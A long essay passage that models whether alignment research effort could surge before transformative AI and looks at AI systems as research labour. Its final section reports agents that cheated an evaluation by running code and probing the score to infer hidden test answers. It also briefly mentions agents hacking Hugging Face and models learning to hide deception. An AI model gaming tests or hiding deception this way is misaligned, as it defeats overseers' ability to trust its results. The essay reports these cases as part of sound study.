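Two striking anecdotes can't show how often experts are this wrong, and the nuclear case is also evidence that signs can appear early. In August 1939, six years before Hiroshima, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs, so at least a few physicists saw a sign early. But the government's first grant was $6,000, and large spending began only in 1942 and 1943. Disbelief and slow decisions caused more of the delay than the lack of a sign did.

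One early reader of the essay gave a reason why the predicted wait may not shorten as the event gets closer. Someone who rolls a 20-sided die until it shows a 1 always expects 20 more rolls, even just before the last one. AI progress is more predictable than that, because the length of task that AI systems can complete has followed a measurable trend. But forecasters can't tell from this trend which task length would make AI transformative.

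Another reader suggested asking AI researchers in advance what would alarm them. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) came close to this in a set of interviews, 22 of which covered milestones that would change the participant's mind. The participants didn't agree on one milestone. Coding ability came up eight times, a working demonstration of autonomous research five times and a large boost to researchers' productivity three times. Two participants named a decision by AI companies to keep their best models to themselves, which outsiders might not notice until much later.

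### Whether people with money and talent would believe it

Grace (2021), who agreed with about half of Yudkowsky's essay, replied that people don't need an alarm. Real fire alarms often fail to make groups leave. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the participant surrounded by actors stayed even though an alarm was also ringing. Grace thinks societies usually respond to danger through mounting evidence, spreading discussion and a few people who risk embarrassment by speaking early, and that fear of looking foolish slows this process but doesn't stop it.

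If Grace is right, effort would grow faster over several years rather than jump at a single moment, and readers of a headcount chart might not be able to tell an emergency surge from continued growth at a higher rate.

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, has behaved much as Grace would predict. It gives shorter timelines as its first reason for expanding its AI work. The head of that work attributes the change to rapid progress in capabilities, AI agents that write software, AI companies' revenue growth and personal experience of using AI, but admits uncertainty about the dates. In 2025 the organisation also set up a team to plan for transformative AI arriving within a few years. The field depends on so few donors that one funder's change of mind can start a surge in money, even if not everyone agrees that transformative AI is imminent.

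But Coefficient was already the field's largest funder. Yudkowsky recalled that at MIRI, an alignment research group, people who had donated one year usually donated the next, while those who had planned to give "next year" were often still planning to a year later. An existing donor's accelerated giving is therefore weak evidence that people who have given nothing will start. It is even weaker evidence about researchers, since thousands of them would have to decide separately to change careers.

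### The surge in attention in 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). His post had more than 70 million views within a day, according to PBS News Hour, and 159 million two days after the resignation, according to Newton (2026) in *The AI safety vibe shift*. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) noted in *AISN #81* that calls for a slowdown from the heads of AI companies drew more attention to the subject.

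When other researchers had resigned with similar warnings, few people outside the field noticed. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, argues that this resignation drew wide attention because of events earlier in the year, including mathematical breakthroughs and an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones for the first time*, a forum user who had found the arguments for extinction risk convincing since 2022, but had not done much about them, describes taking the danger seriously only after the Hugging Face attack.

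This fits Grace's account of mounting evidence. Yudkowsky also correctly predicted that any general panic would start more or less by accident. A resignation is weak evidence of how close transformative AI is. The same post would probably have attracted little notice a year earlier, so the date of the alarm depended partly on luck.

Funding has risen along with attention. When the new grantmaking platform Lightcone Commons launched in July, it expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million in its first round. By November, Manifund reported an expected total of about $45 million. Governments have also begun to fund larger projects. In October, Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to LawZero, a nonprofit that the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio founded to build AI that is safe by design.

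Nobody has yet shown that the September events increased the number of experienced alignment researchers. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, so his resignation took one person away from AI development and adds one to alignment only if he changes field. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026) announced a move to METR, which tests AI systems for danger. He already worked on safety at Anthropic, so his move doesn't change the total number of experienced researchers.

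The same distinction applies to Bengio's (2026) appeal of 8 October, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He asked company researchers to consider leaving and said that groups like LawZero lack time and people. The field would grow only if capabilities researchers followed this advice and switched to alignment. A hundred of them would add 10% to a field of 1,000.

There don't seem to be any published figures for applications or course enrolments since September. It is also too early to see a change in headcount, because of when the training programmes run. Applications for the autumn fellowship at MATS closed on 7 June, three months before Coxon's post. ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, closed applications on 13 September for a programme running from 18 January to 26 March 2027. Someone who read the post and applied to ERA at once would finish more than six months after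 the post appeared, and would then have to find a job.

Most people who take an interest in AI safety never work in the field. BlueDot Impact has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022, and hundreds of them now do. If the number is 300, the rate is about 3%, and another 10,000 students would eventually supply about 300 workers, some of them in policy or other non-technical jobs.

### Where the resources would go

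Signs that AI will soon be powerful are also signs that it will soon be profitable. Coefficient cites AI companies' revenue growth as one reason to spend more on safety, but investors can see the same growth as a reason to put more money into the companies. OpenAI alone planned to add about 3,500 employees between March and the end of 2026, which is more than the highest estimate of the size of the whole technical safety field. Unless a warning persuades a much larger share of people to choose alignment, it will add far more workers to AI development than to alignment.

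Company staff who accept the warning may still not act on it. According to Benton, competition pushes every leading developer to underinvest in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. Bengio quotes Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and tried to make their own work as safe as they could, even though some saw a decent chance of disaster. These colleagues already believe that AI is dangerous and close, and a clearer warning wouldn't remove the pressure that keeps them in their current work.

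Much of the public concern in 2026 has gone into politics. *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026) covered an open letter whose signatories also want companies to disclose security breaches. *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) described a struggle to turn the industry's warnings into action. Regulation could reduce risk more than extra research would, but in a projection it mainly changes when transformative AI arrives, so it shouldn't also count as research effort.

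### COVID-19, the Manhattan Project and Apollo

Scientists can change subject quickly in an emergency. *The evolving role of preprints in the dissemination of COVID-19 research* (Fraser et al., 2021) reports that more than 125,000 articles on COVID-19 were released within ten months of the first confirmed case. *The rapid, massive growth of COVID-19 authors in the scientific literature* (Ioannidis et al., 2021) found about 210,000 publications by August 2021, just under 4% of everything the Scopus database had indexed for 2020 and 2021. About 720,000 people wrote these publications, and half of them had published at least five full papers in their careers, so the surge included many experienced scientists.

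If 4% of the AI developers that CSET counted in the United States moved to alignment, the field would gain about 20,000 people and grow to at least ten times its present size. Many people in neighbouring fields already have relevant skills, as was the case with COVID.

However, counts of COVID authors greatly overstate the labour involved. There were more than three times as many authors as papers, and many contributed to a single paper before returning to their usual work. Most could also keep their laboratories, supervisors and salaries. A heart specialist could study heart damage in COVID patients using familiar methods, while a specialist in making chips run faster has no obvious place to start in alignment.

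COVID vaccine developers also had a clear target. Researchers published the virus's genome in January 2020, and earlier work on related viruses had shown which protein to aim at. Developers could then compare infections among vaccinated and unvaccinated people in trials, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December. Alignment has no equivalent trial, because nobody can safely release a superhuman system to one group of people and compare them with another. An alignment surge would also have to come before the damage, whereas the vaccine effort began after COVID had started killing people.

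The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme show how quickly a government can expand a project. The annual figures below come from *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009) and are not adjusted for inflation.

| Year of large-scale funding | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| First | $16M (1942) | $160M (1962) |
| Second | $344M (1943) | $617M (1963) |
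| Third | $939M (1944) | $2,273M (1964) |
| Fourth | $610M (1945) | $2,615M (1965) |
| Fifth | $281M (1946) | $2,967M (1966) |

Manhattan Project spending rose almost 60-fold in two years. Most of the money paid for factories to produce uranium and plutonium, and less than a tenth went to the Los Alamos laboratory and to research elsewhere. The workforce peaked at about 125,000 in mid-1944, but most of them built or ran plants. Money can quickly buy the computing power that alignment research needs, but the field has no construction programme that could usefully employ 80,000 people.

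Apollo is a better guide to the growth of skilled labour. The number of people working for NASA and its contractors rose from about 47,000 in 1960 to 411,000 in 1965, or 54% a year. Contractors employed nine-tenths of the 1965 workforce, and many were established aircraft makers that already had engineers, managers and workshops. AI companies could similarly expand alignment research by reassigning whole teams and their managers, which would avoid much of the supervision problem. To do so, they would again have to put alignment ahead of their products.

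Both projects had goals that everyone could recognise once they were met. By 1942 physicists knew roughly how much uranium or plutonium a bomb would need and that they had to bring it together fast. They didn't know which production method would work, so the government paid for several at once. A rich funder could also back many approaches to alignment, but might not be able to tell which had succeeded.

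The Manhattan Project is also a discouraging precedent because it suggests that an emergency surge may go toward building a technology rather than controlling it. The first warnings led the United States to try to build the bomb before Germany could, and international control became a serious proposal only in 1946. As Bengio recounts, the American plan for it failed within a year because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would leave the race first. Governments that become convinced AI is imminent may well start a Manhattan Project to build it.

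### How the length of notice limits the surge

A forecaster who models a surge usually picks a multiple, such as ten times the normal effort for the last year. But effort can reach ten times its normal level only if the notice is long enough to recruit and train the people. Suppose the field would otherwise stay at b researchers, the notice lasts N years, newcomers contribute nothing during an initial delay of d years, and effort then grows at a continuous rate r. The extra effort by the deadline is

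Extra effort = b × [(exp(r(N − d)) − 1)/r − (N − d)]

if N is greater than d, and zero otherwise. The table applies this to a field of 1,000 people. In the slower case, effort doubles every year after a one-year delay, which is already faster growth than NASA's workforce achieved. In the faster case, it triples every year after only six months.

| Length of notice | Extra researcher-years, slower case | Extra researcher-years, faster case |
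|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0 | 0 |
| 1 year | 0 | 170 |
| 2 years | 440 | 2,300 |
| 3 years | 2,300 | 10,800 |
| 4 years | 7,100 | 38,200 |

A tenfold surge lasting one year would add 9,000 researcher-years. Adding that much in the slower case would take about four and a quarter years of notice. The last entry in the faster case is hardly believable, since the field would have 47,000 people by the deadline, but the entries for one and two years are small even on these generous assumptions.

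The size of the surge therefore depends on how abruptly AI arrives. Someone who thinks AI could go from unthreatening to transformative within a year can't also count on a large surge, unless people respond to ambiguous signs well before that year begins. A gradual arrival leaves more time to respond, but each step is easier to dismiss, so people may have much less useful warning than the length of the transition suggests.

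When the length of notice is uncertain, its average is a poor guide to how much effort a surge would add. If no notice and four years' notice are equally likely, the expected extra effort in the slower case is about 3,500 researcher-years, eight times as much as two years' notice would give, but there is a 50% chance of no surge.

### Surprise, false alarms and races

Yudkowsky gave substantial probability to a secret project that the world learns about only once it is finished, as most people learned of the atomic bomb from the news about Hiroshima. Only the developers' own staff could then respond before the deadline. If the leading companies moved 500 researchers to alignment six months before it, they would gain at most 250 researcher-years, a quarter of a normal year's work for a field of 1,000. They could redirect computing power faster than people, and they have plenty to redirect,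 since safety took only about 6% of Anthropic's research compute in July.

A false alarm can leave the field worse off than no alarm. Suppose an alarm doubles a field of 1,000 researchers for two years, transformative AI doesn't arrive, and disappointed donors then keep the field below its old size for eight years. The alarm adds 2,000 researcher-years, but if the field stays at 750 people for those eight years, the slump cancels the gain. A milder slump leaves the field ahead, because the research done during the alarm remains useful.

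The larger harm may be that fewer people respond next time. Critics already use missed forecasts to discredit warnings about AI. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, endorses an essay claiming that the predictions of people who warn about AI have nearly all been wrong. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping* complains that forecasters in effective altruism keep postponing their dates for AGI. AI progress has since made much of that essay outdated, but it was written when those dates had slipped by only two or three years. If the alarm of 2026 proves ten years early, the reaction will be much stronger.

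In the third case, a correct warning comes two years before the deadline but also makes rival developers race. With a steady 1,000 researchers and no warning, the field would do 2,000 researcher-years of work before the deadline. In the slower case above, the warning raises that to 2,440. But if racing brings the deadline forward by six months, the field does only 1,500 researcher-years of ordinary work and the surge adds just 100, for a total of 1,600, which is less than with no warning. An agreement among developers to keep to the original date would then add about 840 researcher-years, nearly twice the 440 that the surge adds without a race.

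## Whether late research is worth as much as early research

The totals so far count every researcher-year equally, whenever it happens. This matters most for an emergency surge, which packs much of its work into the last year or two. If late work is worth several times as much as present work, even a short surge could achieve more than a decade of steady effort would, but if late work is worth much less, a surge that is enormous in researcher-years would barely change the chance of finishing in time.

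### Ord's five effects

Ord described four effects that favour early work and one, nearsightedness, that favours late work. People see a problem less clearly the further in the future it is. Someone who spends a decade on methods for making self-improving AI safe may learn that another part of the problem mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Waiting would have let them choose better, and perhaps use better tools.

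The other four effects are course setting, self-improvement, growth and serial depth. Course setting means finding out that a field is heading the wrong way, which helps more the earlier it happens. Self-improvement includes education and better management, and people who improve early have longer to benefit. Growth means using labour now to get more labour later. Ord thought an early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred extra hours of labour. Serial depth is the number of steps that must follow one another, as the second storey of a skyscraper must follow the first no matter how many builders there are.

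Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. But labour spent on growth or course setting could plausibly be worth ten times as much as it would be later. Ord was least certain about serial depth. Saving all the labour for the final year would obviously be a mistake, but judging by examples from business, a head start of a couple of years at most might be enough.

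The guess of a tenth was for a distant deadline. Ord cited a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate was a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and advised spending the next decade mostly on growth, self-improvement and course setting, leaving more of the specific research until later. That decade is over, and the field's largest funder now plans for transformative AI within a few years. So research done today is fairly late on Ord's scale, and nearsightedness should reduce its value much less.

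A tenth may be too low even for distant deadlines. By the median estimate that Cotton-Barratt collected in 2015, work done then was only 1.5 times as relevant to early AI as to later AI, so if AI arrived several decades later, the work would lose only a third of its relevance.

Ord also acknowledged that some early research has indirect benefits, such as showing whether a risk is credible and persuading academics to take it seriously. One reader added that a movement needs to form around real research, because people who only talk about doing research attract others who like to talk about it.

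### Why research may be worth more near the end

Today's AI systems are imperfect stand-ins for the ones that could cause a catastrophe, so an experiment on them may measure something the later systems don't share. Some people in the field conclude that most current safety work is worth less than a tenth as much as work done close to a catastrophe, though they think the average gap is smaller. This view can justify faster AI progress. If faster progress removes a year of research now but adds six months near the end, and late research is worth twice as much per year, the gain offsets the loss.

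Others expect 90% of the useful work to happen between the training of the first truly dangerous model and its use inside the company that built it. Few people could take part, since the company's safety team may be much smaller than the whole field is today. Each day the company waits to use the model could also cost it a billion dollars in revenue.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) divides safety progress into stages. Before AGI exists, researchers can only study earlier systems and develop theories and methods that might apply to AGI. Once it exists, they get a "safety windfall" because they can examine the real system, test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up their work. Progress then slows as they run out of easier problems.

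The table gives the rates in the scenarios from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. If the risk of catastrophe falls by a fraction g in a year, that year's progress is −ln(1 − g). The last column compares this with the progress in a year when risk falls by 10%.

| Stage | Length | Annual fall in risk | Relative progress per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AGI exists | 0 to 20 years | 5% or 10% | 0.5 or 1 |
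| Just after | 0.3 years | 70% | 11 |
| Next | 1 year | 25% | 2.7 |
| Next | 5 years | 5% or 10% | 0.5 or 1 |
| After that | No limit | 2% | 0.2 |

Risk falls by 48% in the first 16 months after AGI exists. If research before AGI reduces risk by 10% a year, the same reduction would take just over six years. A year of research during those 16 months is therefore worth, on average, 4.7 times as much as a year before AGI, or nearly ten times as much if the earlier rate is 5%.

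These figures can't be used directly as weights on researcher-years. Bostrom assumed the rates rather than estimating them from data. They also describe progress per calendar year, so part of the windfall may come from more people or more AI labour, which a projection already counts as effort. The windfall also comes only after the system exists, so a developer has to delay deployment to benefit from it, but Bostrom puts the current leader a few months ahead of its rivals. A developer that deploys at once loses nearly all of the windfall.

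### Byrnes's case against waiting

*“Endgame Safety” for AGI*, by the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes, accepts that some safety work has to wait. For example, nobody can check an AGI's source code for bugs before the code exists. But Byrnes rejects two conclusions that people draw from this.

One argument is that AGI should come sooner so that the important work can start. Byrnes replies that this is like having every alignment researcher hibernate for several years and then go back to work. He argues that the final stage will come anyway, and the field would lose everything it could have learned before then. A reader objected that hardly anyone holds such a simple view. A more careful version is that if AGI comes early, developers will have less spare computing power, so the dangerous stage will go more slowly. Byrnes finds this fragile because it depends on guessing which shortages will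 hold back AI and which will hold back safety.

The other conclusion is that the field should move resources from present research to the final stage, when researchers will know more. Byrnes has several replies:

- Late researchers will be in a severe hurry, because if they don't deploy their system soon, someone less careful probably will.
- Ten times as many people can't do most things ten times as fast. Conceptual research, which works out how to think about a problem, is especially likely to need years. Here Byrnes refers readers to Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, for a fuller discussion.
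- Even good ideas take years to win acceptance, and so do complex tools to build and test.
- Rapid hiring brings in people with less relevant knowledge, who need training.
- Early findings can influence which kind of AGI developers build. Once one approach is nearly finished, a safer alternative can't catch up.
- Delaying deployment will be even harder once many powerful actors think AGI is within reach.
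- Researchers who see a model deceive people may still not know how to stop it. Their fix might only teach the model to hide its deception better, or the real solution might be to start again, with no time left to do so.

Byrnes also thought the final stage might already have begun, though he considered this unlikely. The possibility is harder to dismiss in 2026, and if the stage has begun, present research differs much less from late research.

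The argument about acceptance is weaker than it looks. Byrnes gives evolution and plate tectonics as cases where some opponents had to die before the field could agree. But *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2025) cites studies that found senior scientists accepted plate tectonics sooner than junior ones. A developer also needs to convince only the people who decide how to train and deploy its models, not a whole field.

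Several of the other arguments concern how much time there will be rather than what a researcher-year is worth. Time pressure and the difficulty of delay shorten the final stage, so they should be accounted for in the estimated arrival date. Weaker recruits and irreversible design choices do reduce the value of late work.

The effect of serial depth is easiest to see with a formula that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Suppose a share s of the remaining work must happen in sequence, and people can divide up the rest perfectly. With m times as many people, the work goes faster by a factor of

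1 / (s + (1 − s)/m)

If 30% of the work is sequential, ten times as many people finish it only 2.7 times as fast, so each researcher-year is worth about 0.27 of one at the original staffing level. Even unlimited staff could finish only 3.3 times as fast. If 10% is sequential, ten times as many people finish 5.3 times as fast. The value of late work therefore depends on how many people do it as well as when they do it.

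Nobody knows what share of alignment research must be done in sequence. A reader who agreed with Byrnes thought the field mainly lacked conceptual insights that must come one after another. But the same reader thought alignment research would eventually have stopped making progress if machine learning had stayed at its 2007 level for 50 years. Some of the steps are experiments that need better AI.

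### What it costs people to change field

Most of the people in a large surge would come from other fields, so their first years might be less productive. Ryan Hill and colleagues found that the further scientists move from their earlier research, the less impact their new work has (*The pivot penalty in research*, Nature, 2025).

An anonymous reviewer of the earlier working paper, in *Evaluation 1 of “Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology”* (2025), praised the data and the method's broad applicability but suggested other explanations for the penalty: rewards may arrive at different times, and journals' preferences may have changed. The reviewer also questioned the use of journals instead of fields in the analysis. If work in a new area takes longer to attract citations, the penalty would partly reflect late recognition rather than poor research. Late recognition would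 still reduce the value of a surge just before the deadline, because developers would have to notice the work in time to use it.

The penalty for changing fields starts early in a career. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that applicants changing discipline are less likely to be admitted to doctoral programmes. Those who get in are less likely to graduate and no more likely than others to produce exceptional research. Applicants at this stage have no established reputation to lose, so part of the problem seems to be missing knowledge or a poor fit. But a recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline appeared to remove about three-quarters of the admissions penalty. If alignment works the same way, researchers who already know people in the field would find it easier to get in.

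Machine learning is a more encouraging case. Bao and colleagues followed 5,359 researchers who had published at two leading conferences between 2003 and 2012, before deep learning took over the field. For each year, they measured how closely a researcher's new papers resembled their earlier ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. From 2013 on, researchers who scored 20 points lower, and so had changed direction more, published about 0.6 fewer papers a year at these conferences, but their papers ranked about 3.6 percentile points higher in citations.

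Something similar could happen close to transformative AI if a new kind of system makes older alignment methods obsolete. Experienced researchers would then lose part of their advantage, and newcomers would have less to catch up on. But the researchers in this study stayed within machine learning, and someone who comes to alignment from pure mathematics has much more to learn. The results also describe only those who kept publishing at the top conferences.

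Persuading scientists to change direction can also be expensive. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied how scientists responded to targeted funding from the US National Institutes of Health. Myers considered a one-standard-deviation change in a scientist's work qualitatively small, but estimated in an earlier abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), that it takes a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. That implies ordinary funding of about $330,000 a year.

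At that price, moving 1,000 researchers would cost $1 billion a year, most of what philanthropists are committing to AI safety in 2026. The true figure could be much lower, because fear of a catastrophe might move people who would ignore a grant. The estimate is also for biomedical scientists, whose costs and careers differ from those of AI researchers. The published version of the paper found that targeted grants may attract more productive scientists, which could more than make up for the extra cost.

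### Putting a weight on effort

A projection can include all this through a weight w(t), the value of a researcher-year at time t compared with one today. Today's weight is 1. Weighted cumulative effort is then

C_w(T) = C₀ + ∫₀ᵀ w(t) · e(t) dt

For simplicity, we leave the past stock C₀ unweighted here. In principle it needs a weight too, since much early research may have been on the wrong problem.

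The weight should leave out anything the projection already counts. The effort rate e(t) already includes growth, which Ord listed as a reason to act early, and research by AI systems. One of Ord's readers argued that early work matters more because few other people are doing it. That is a good reason to enter a small field, but the logarithm in the completion probability already accounts for it.

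In this example, a field has already done 3,500 researcher-years of work, roughly the middle of the earlier estimates plus the work of 2026. It keeps 1,000 researchers for eight years, then has 10,000 for the last two years before the deadline. The surge does happen, and w stays at 1 until it begins. As before, required effort is log-uniform over the three tenfold ranges above the past stock.

The surge adds 18,000 researcher-years to what the steady field would have done. These count as 72,000 present researcher-years if late work is worth four times as much as present work, and as 4,500 if it is worth a quarter as much. The table gives the completion probabilities, along with those for a field that grows by 25% a year without a surge.

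| Value of work in the last two years | Steady field | Steady field with surge | 25% growth, no surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times present work | 25% | 47% | 46% |
| Same as present work | 20% | 32% | 36% |
| A quarter of present work | 18% | 22% | 31% |

The surge raises the completion probability by 22 percentage points in the first case, 12 in the second and just under 5 in the third. The weight varies sixteenfold, but the gain varies only about fivefold because of the logarithm.

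The weight given to late research also affects which trajectory does better. With equal weights, steady growth beats the tenfold surge by about four points. The surge does better only if late work is worth at least 2.9 times as much as present work. A fourfold weight is a little below the average for the first 16 months of Bostrom's windfall, compared with research that reduced risk by 10% a year. A weight of a quarter is about what Amdahl's law gives for a tenfold surge when 30% of the work is sequential. Both weights are possible, but there is little evidence for either.

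### Which kinds of work can wait

Tests on real systems gain the most from waiting. A test of whether a model deceives its developers is worth more on the model they are about to deploy than on one from five years earlier. The same is true of attempts to find out what is happening inside a particular model. Researchers still need to build the tools beforehand, or they will spend the final months writing and debugging software.

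Theory is more likely to lose value if it is done late, because each result may depend on the one before. But early theory that assumes a particular kind of AI may not apply to what developers end up building. Theory that applies to many kinds of AI faces less of that risk, so there is more reason to start it early.

The value of training people falls to zero before the deadline. If training takes two years, someone who starts ten years before the deadline can do eight years of research, someone who starts four years before can do two, and someone who starts in the last two years can't do any. Early training is more valuable if late research is worth more. If work in the last two years counts four times, the person who started ten years before contributes the equivalent of 14 present researcher-years instead of eight.

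*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (2025) argues that if AI multiplies what skilled people can do, research skill built today could be worth ten times as much shortly before transformative AI. If AI only adds its own research to theirs, human skill matters much less.

People who don't know when AI will arrive can partly hedge by preparing for an early arrival. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* points out that researchers who do this form a community that can work on other problems if AI arrives late. But it is often useful to start long projects now, so something is lost by putting them off.

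A single average weight can also mislead, because one kind of work may not replace another. Suppose half the researchers in the surge example work on theory, which is worth a quarter as much in the last two years, and half work on tests, which are worth four times as much. The average weight is 2.1, which gives a 40% chance of completion. But if alignment needs both, and each has half the past stock and its own range of required effort spanning three factors of ten, the chance of finishing the theory is only 22%. The chance of finishing both ranges from 11% if their difficulties are unrelated to 22% if they are equally hard. If everyone instead worked on theory for the first eight years and on tests during the surge, the chance of finishing both would rise to between 14% and 25%.

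## AI systems as a source of alignment labour

Starting another copy of an AI system takes minutes, while training an alignment researcher takes years. The number of copies depends on the available computing power, and each new model can make all of them more capable. Research effort could therefore grow much faster than the number of human researchers, and its growth need not be limited by the shortage of senior researchers to train newcomers.

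AI labour can also be cheap. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an experiment at Anthropic, Wen, Qiu and colleagues paid about $22 per hour of research by an AI agent, including computing power. At that price, a 2,000-hour working year costs about $44,000, compared with a guess of $500,000 for a human researcher. The $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026 would buy about 23,000 agent-years. Nobody knows how many human researcher-years that is worth, because an agent may do in an hour what takes a person a week, or may produce nothing useful.

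Ajeya Cotra, who led Coefficient's technical AI safety grantmaking in 2024 and now works at METR, told 80,000 Hours in late 2025 that over 80% of the funder's grant money went to salaries. She thought that in a few years most of it might have to go to running AI systems.

### Adding researchers or multiplying them

How much human headcount will still matter depends on how people and AI systems combine. Let h(t) be the number of human researchers. In an additive model, AI systems do research of their own, equal to that of a(t) people:

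e(t) = h(t) + a(t)

In a multiplicative model, AI makes each person m(t) times as productive:

e(t) = h(t) × m(t)

As an example, consider a hypothetical field with 1,000 researchers and a deadline five years away. AI labour equals the work of 100 people today and triples every year. In the multiplicative model, m starts at 1.1 and rises so that the two models agree if the field stays at 1,000 people. The field has already done 3,500 researcher-years of work, and the required effort is log-uniform over the next three orders of magnitude.

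| Model | Researcher-years, steady field | Researcher-years, 25% growth | Completion probability, steady field | Completion probability, 25% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI labour | 5,000 | 9,200 | 13% | 19% |
| Additive | 27,000 | 31,200 | 31% | 33% |
| Multiplicative | 27,000 | 65,200 | 31% | 43% |

Growth in the number of people adds 6 percentage points without AI, 2 in the additive model and 12 in the multiplicative model. Depending on the model, AI labour can therefore make hiring a third as valuable as it would be without AI, or twice as valuable.

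The additive result also depends on timing. If the deadline were two years away, AI would do only about a quarter of the work, and hiring would help nearly as much as it does without AI. But if AI labour already equalled 1,000 people, hiring over the five years would add just 0.3 points.

*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* leans towards the multiplicative view, with people managing AI research students. One reader replied that supervision skill wouldn't limit research for long. That reader thought the harder problem would be checking AI systems well enough to use the most powerful ones safely, so work on checking methods would help every research topic at once. Consistent with the multiplicative model, another reader found language models useful only on subjects the reader almost understood already, because wrong answers on other subjects were too hard to spot.

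AI labour may well multiply human researchers' output at first, then add to it independently as the systems need less direction. In that case, a person trained today would be most valuable during the first period, which could be short.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on how much AI already speeds up research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers research that makes models more capable. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for 11 weeks. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

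METR's main measure was an Anthropic index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR settled on about 2 for well-specified tasks, but wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

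METR guessed that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's figure in three steps:

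1. Progress comes from better software and from more training compute. If software supplied a share f of earlier progress and compute keeps growing as before, doubling the total requires software to improve 1 + 1/f times as fast. With f between a half and two-thirds, that is 2.5 to 3 times. Cotra uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
2. Finding better software takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour must have risen by the square of 2 to 3, which is 4 to 9 times.
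3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes ever more labour. Cotra's guess for today is about 10 times.

Anthropic's staff estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times, but the agreement with Cotra's result is weaker evidence than it seems. In May, METR (2026) had judged that an Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. Cotra's result also depends heavily on its starting figure. If progress has sped up by 1.4 times instead of two, the first two steps give a labour speed-up of about 3.

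Cotra stresses that a tenfold speed-up is different from ten times as many staff. A researcher who reads, thinks and writes ten times as fast gets through steps that must be done in order sooner, which extra staff can't achieve. But an experiment that needs a week of computing still takes a week.

Most alignment researchers outside AI companies probably get a smaller speed-up. They can't use the companies' unreleased models, and they have much less computing power to run the public ones.

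The speed-up may soon grow. In October 2025, Sam Altman said that OpenAI aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of the year. Recent forecasts of this kind have been too cautious. For example, Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

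### Experiments in which AI did alignment research

A speed-up in building more capable models helps alignment only if it carries over to alignment research. Wen and colleagues tested whether it does on a problem called weak-to-strong supervision, which is to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one, much as people may one day have to supervise systems smarter than themselves. The score runs from 0, if the strong model is no better than its weak teacher, to 1, if it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

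Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for a combined 800 hours over five days and reached 0.97. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings with one another. The run cost about $18,000.

The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because they could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and they looked for new methods while the people tuned old ones. The researchers also tried two of the agents' methods on other problems. One worked for both mathematics and coding, but the other failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the more successful methods in Anthropic's normal training process, on Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

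The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. On coding problems, some ran the programs to see which were correct. Others worked out the hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Tighter limits on submissions mostly led the agents to use their submissions more carefully.

People still made an important contribution by giving each agent a different research direction at the start. Without these directions, the agents did much worse and soon converged on a few similar ideas. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main constraint is shifting from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't game.

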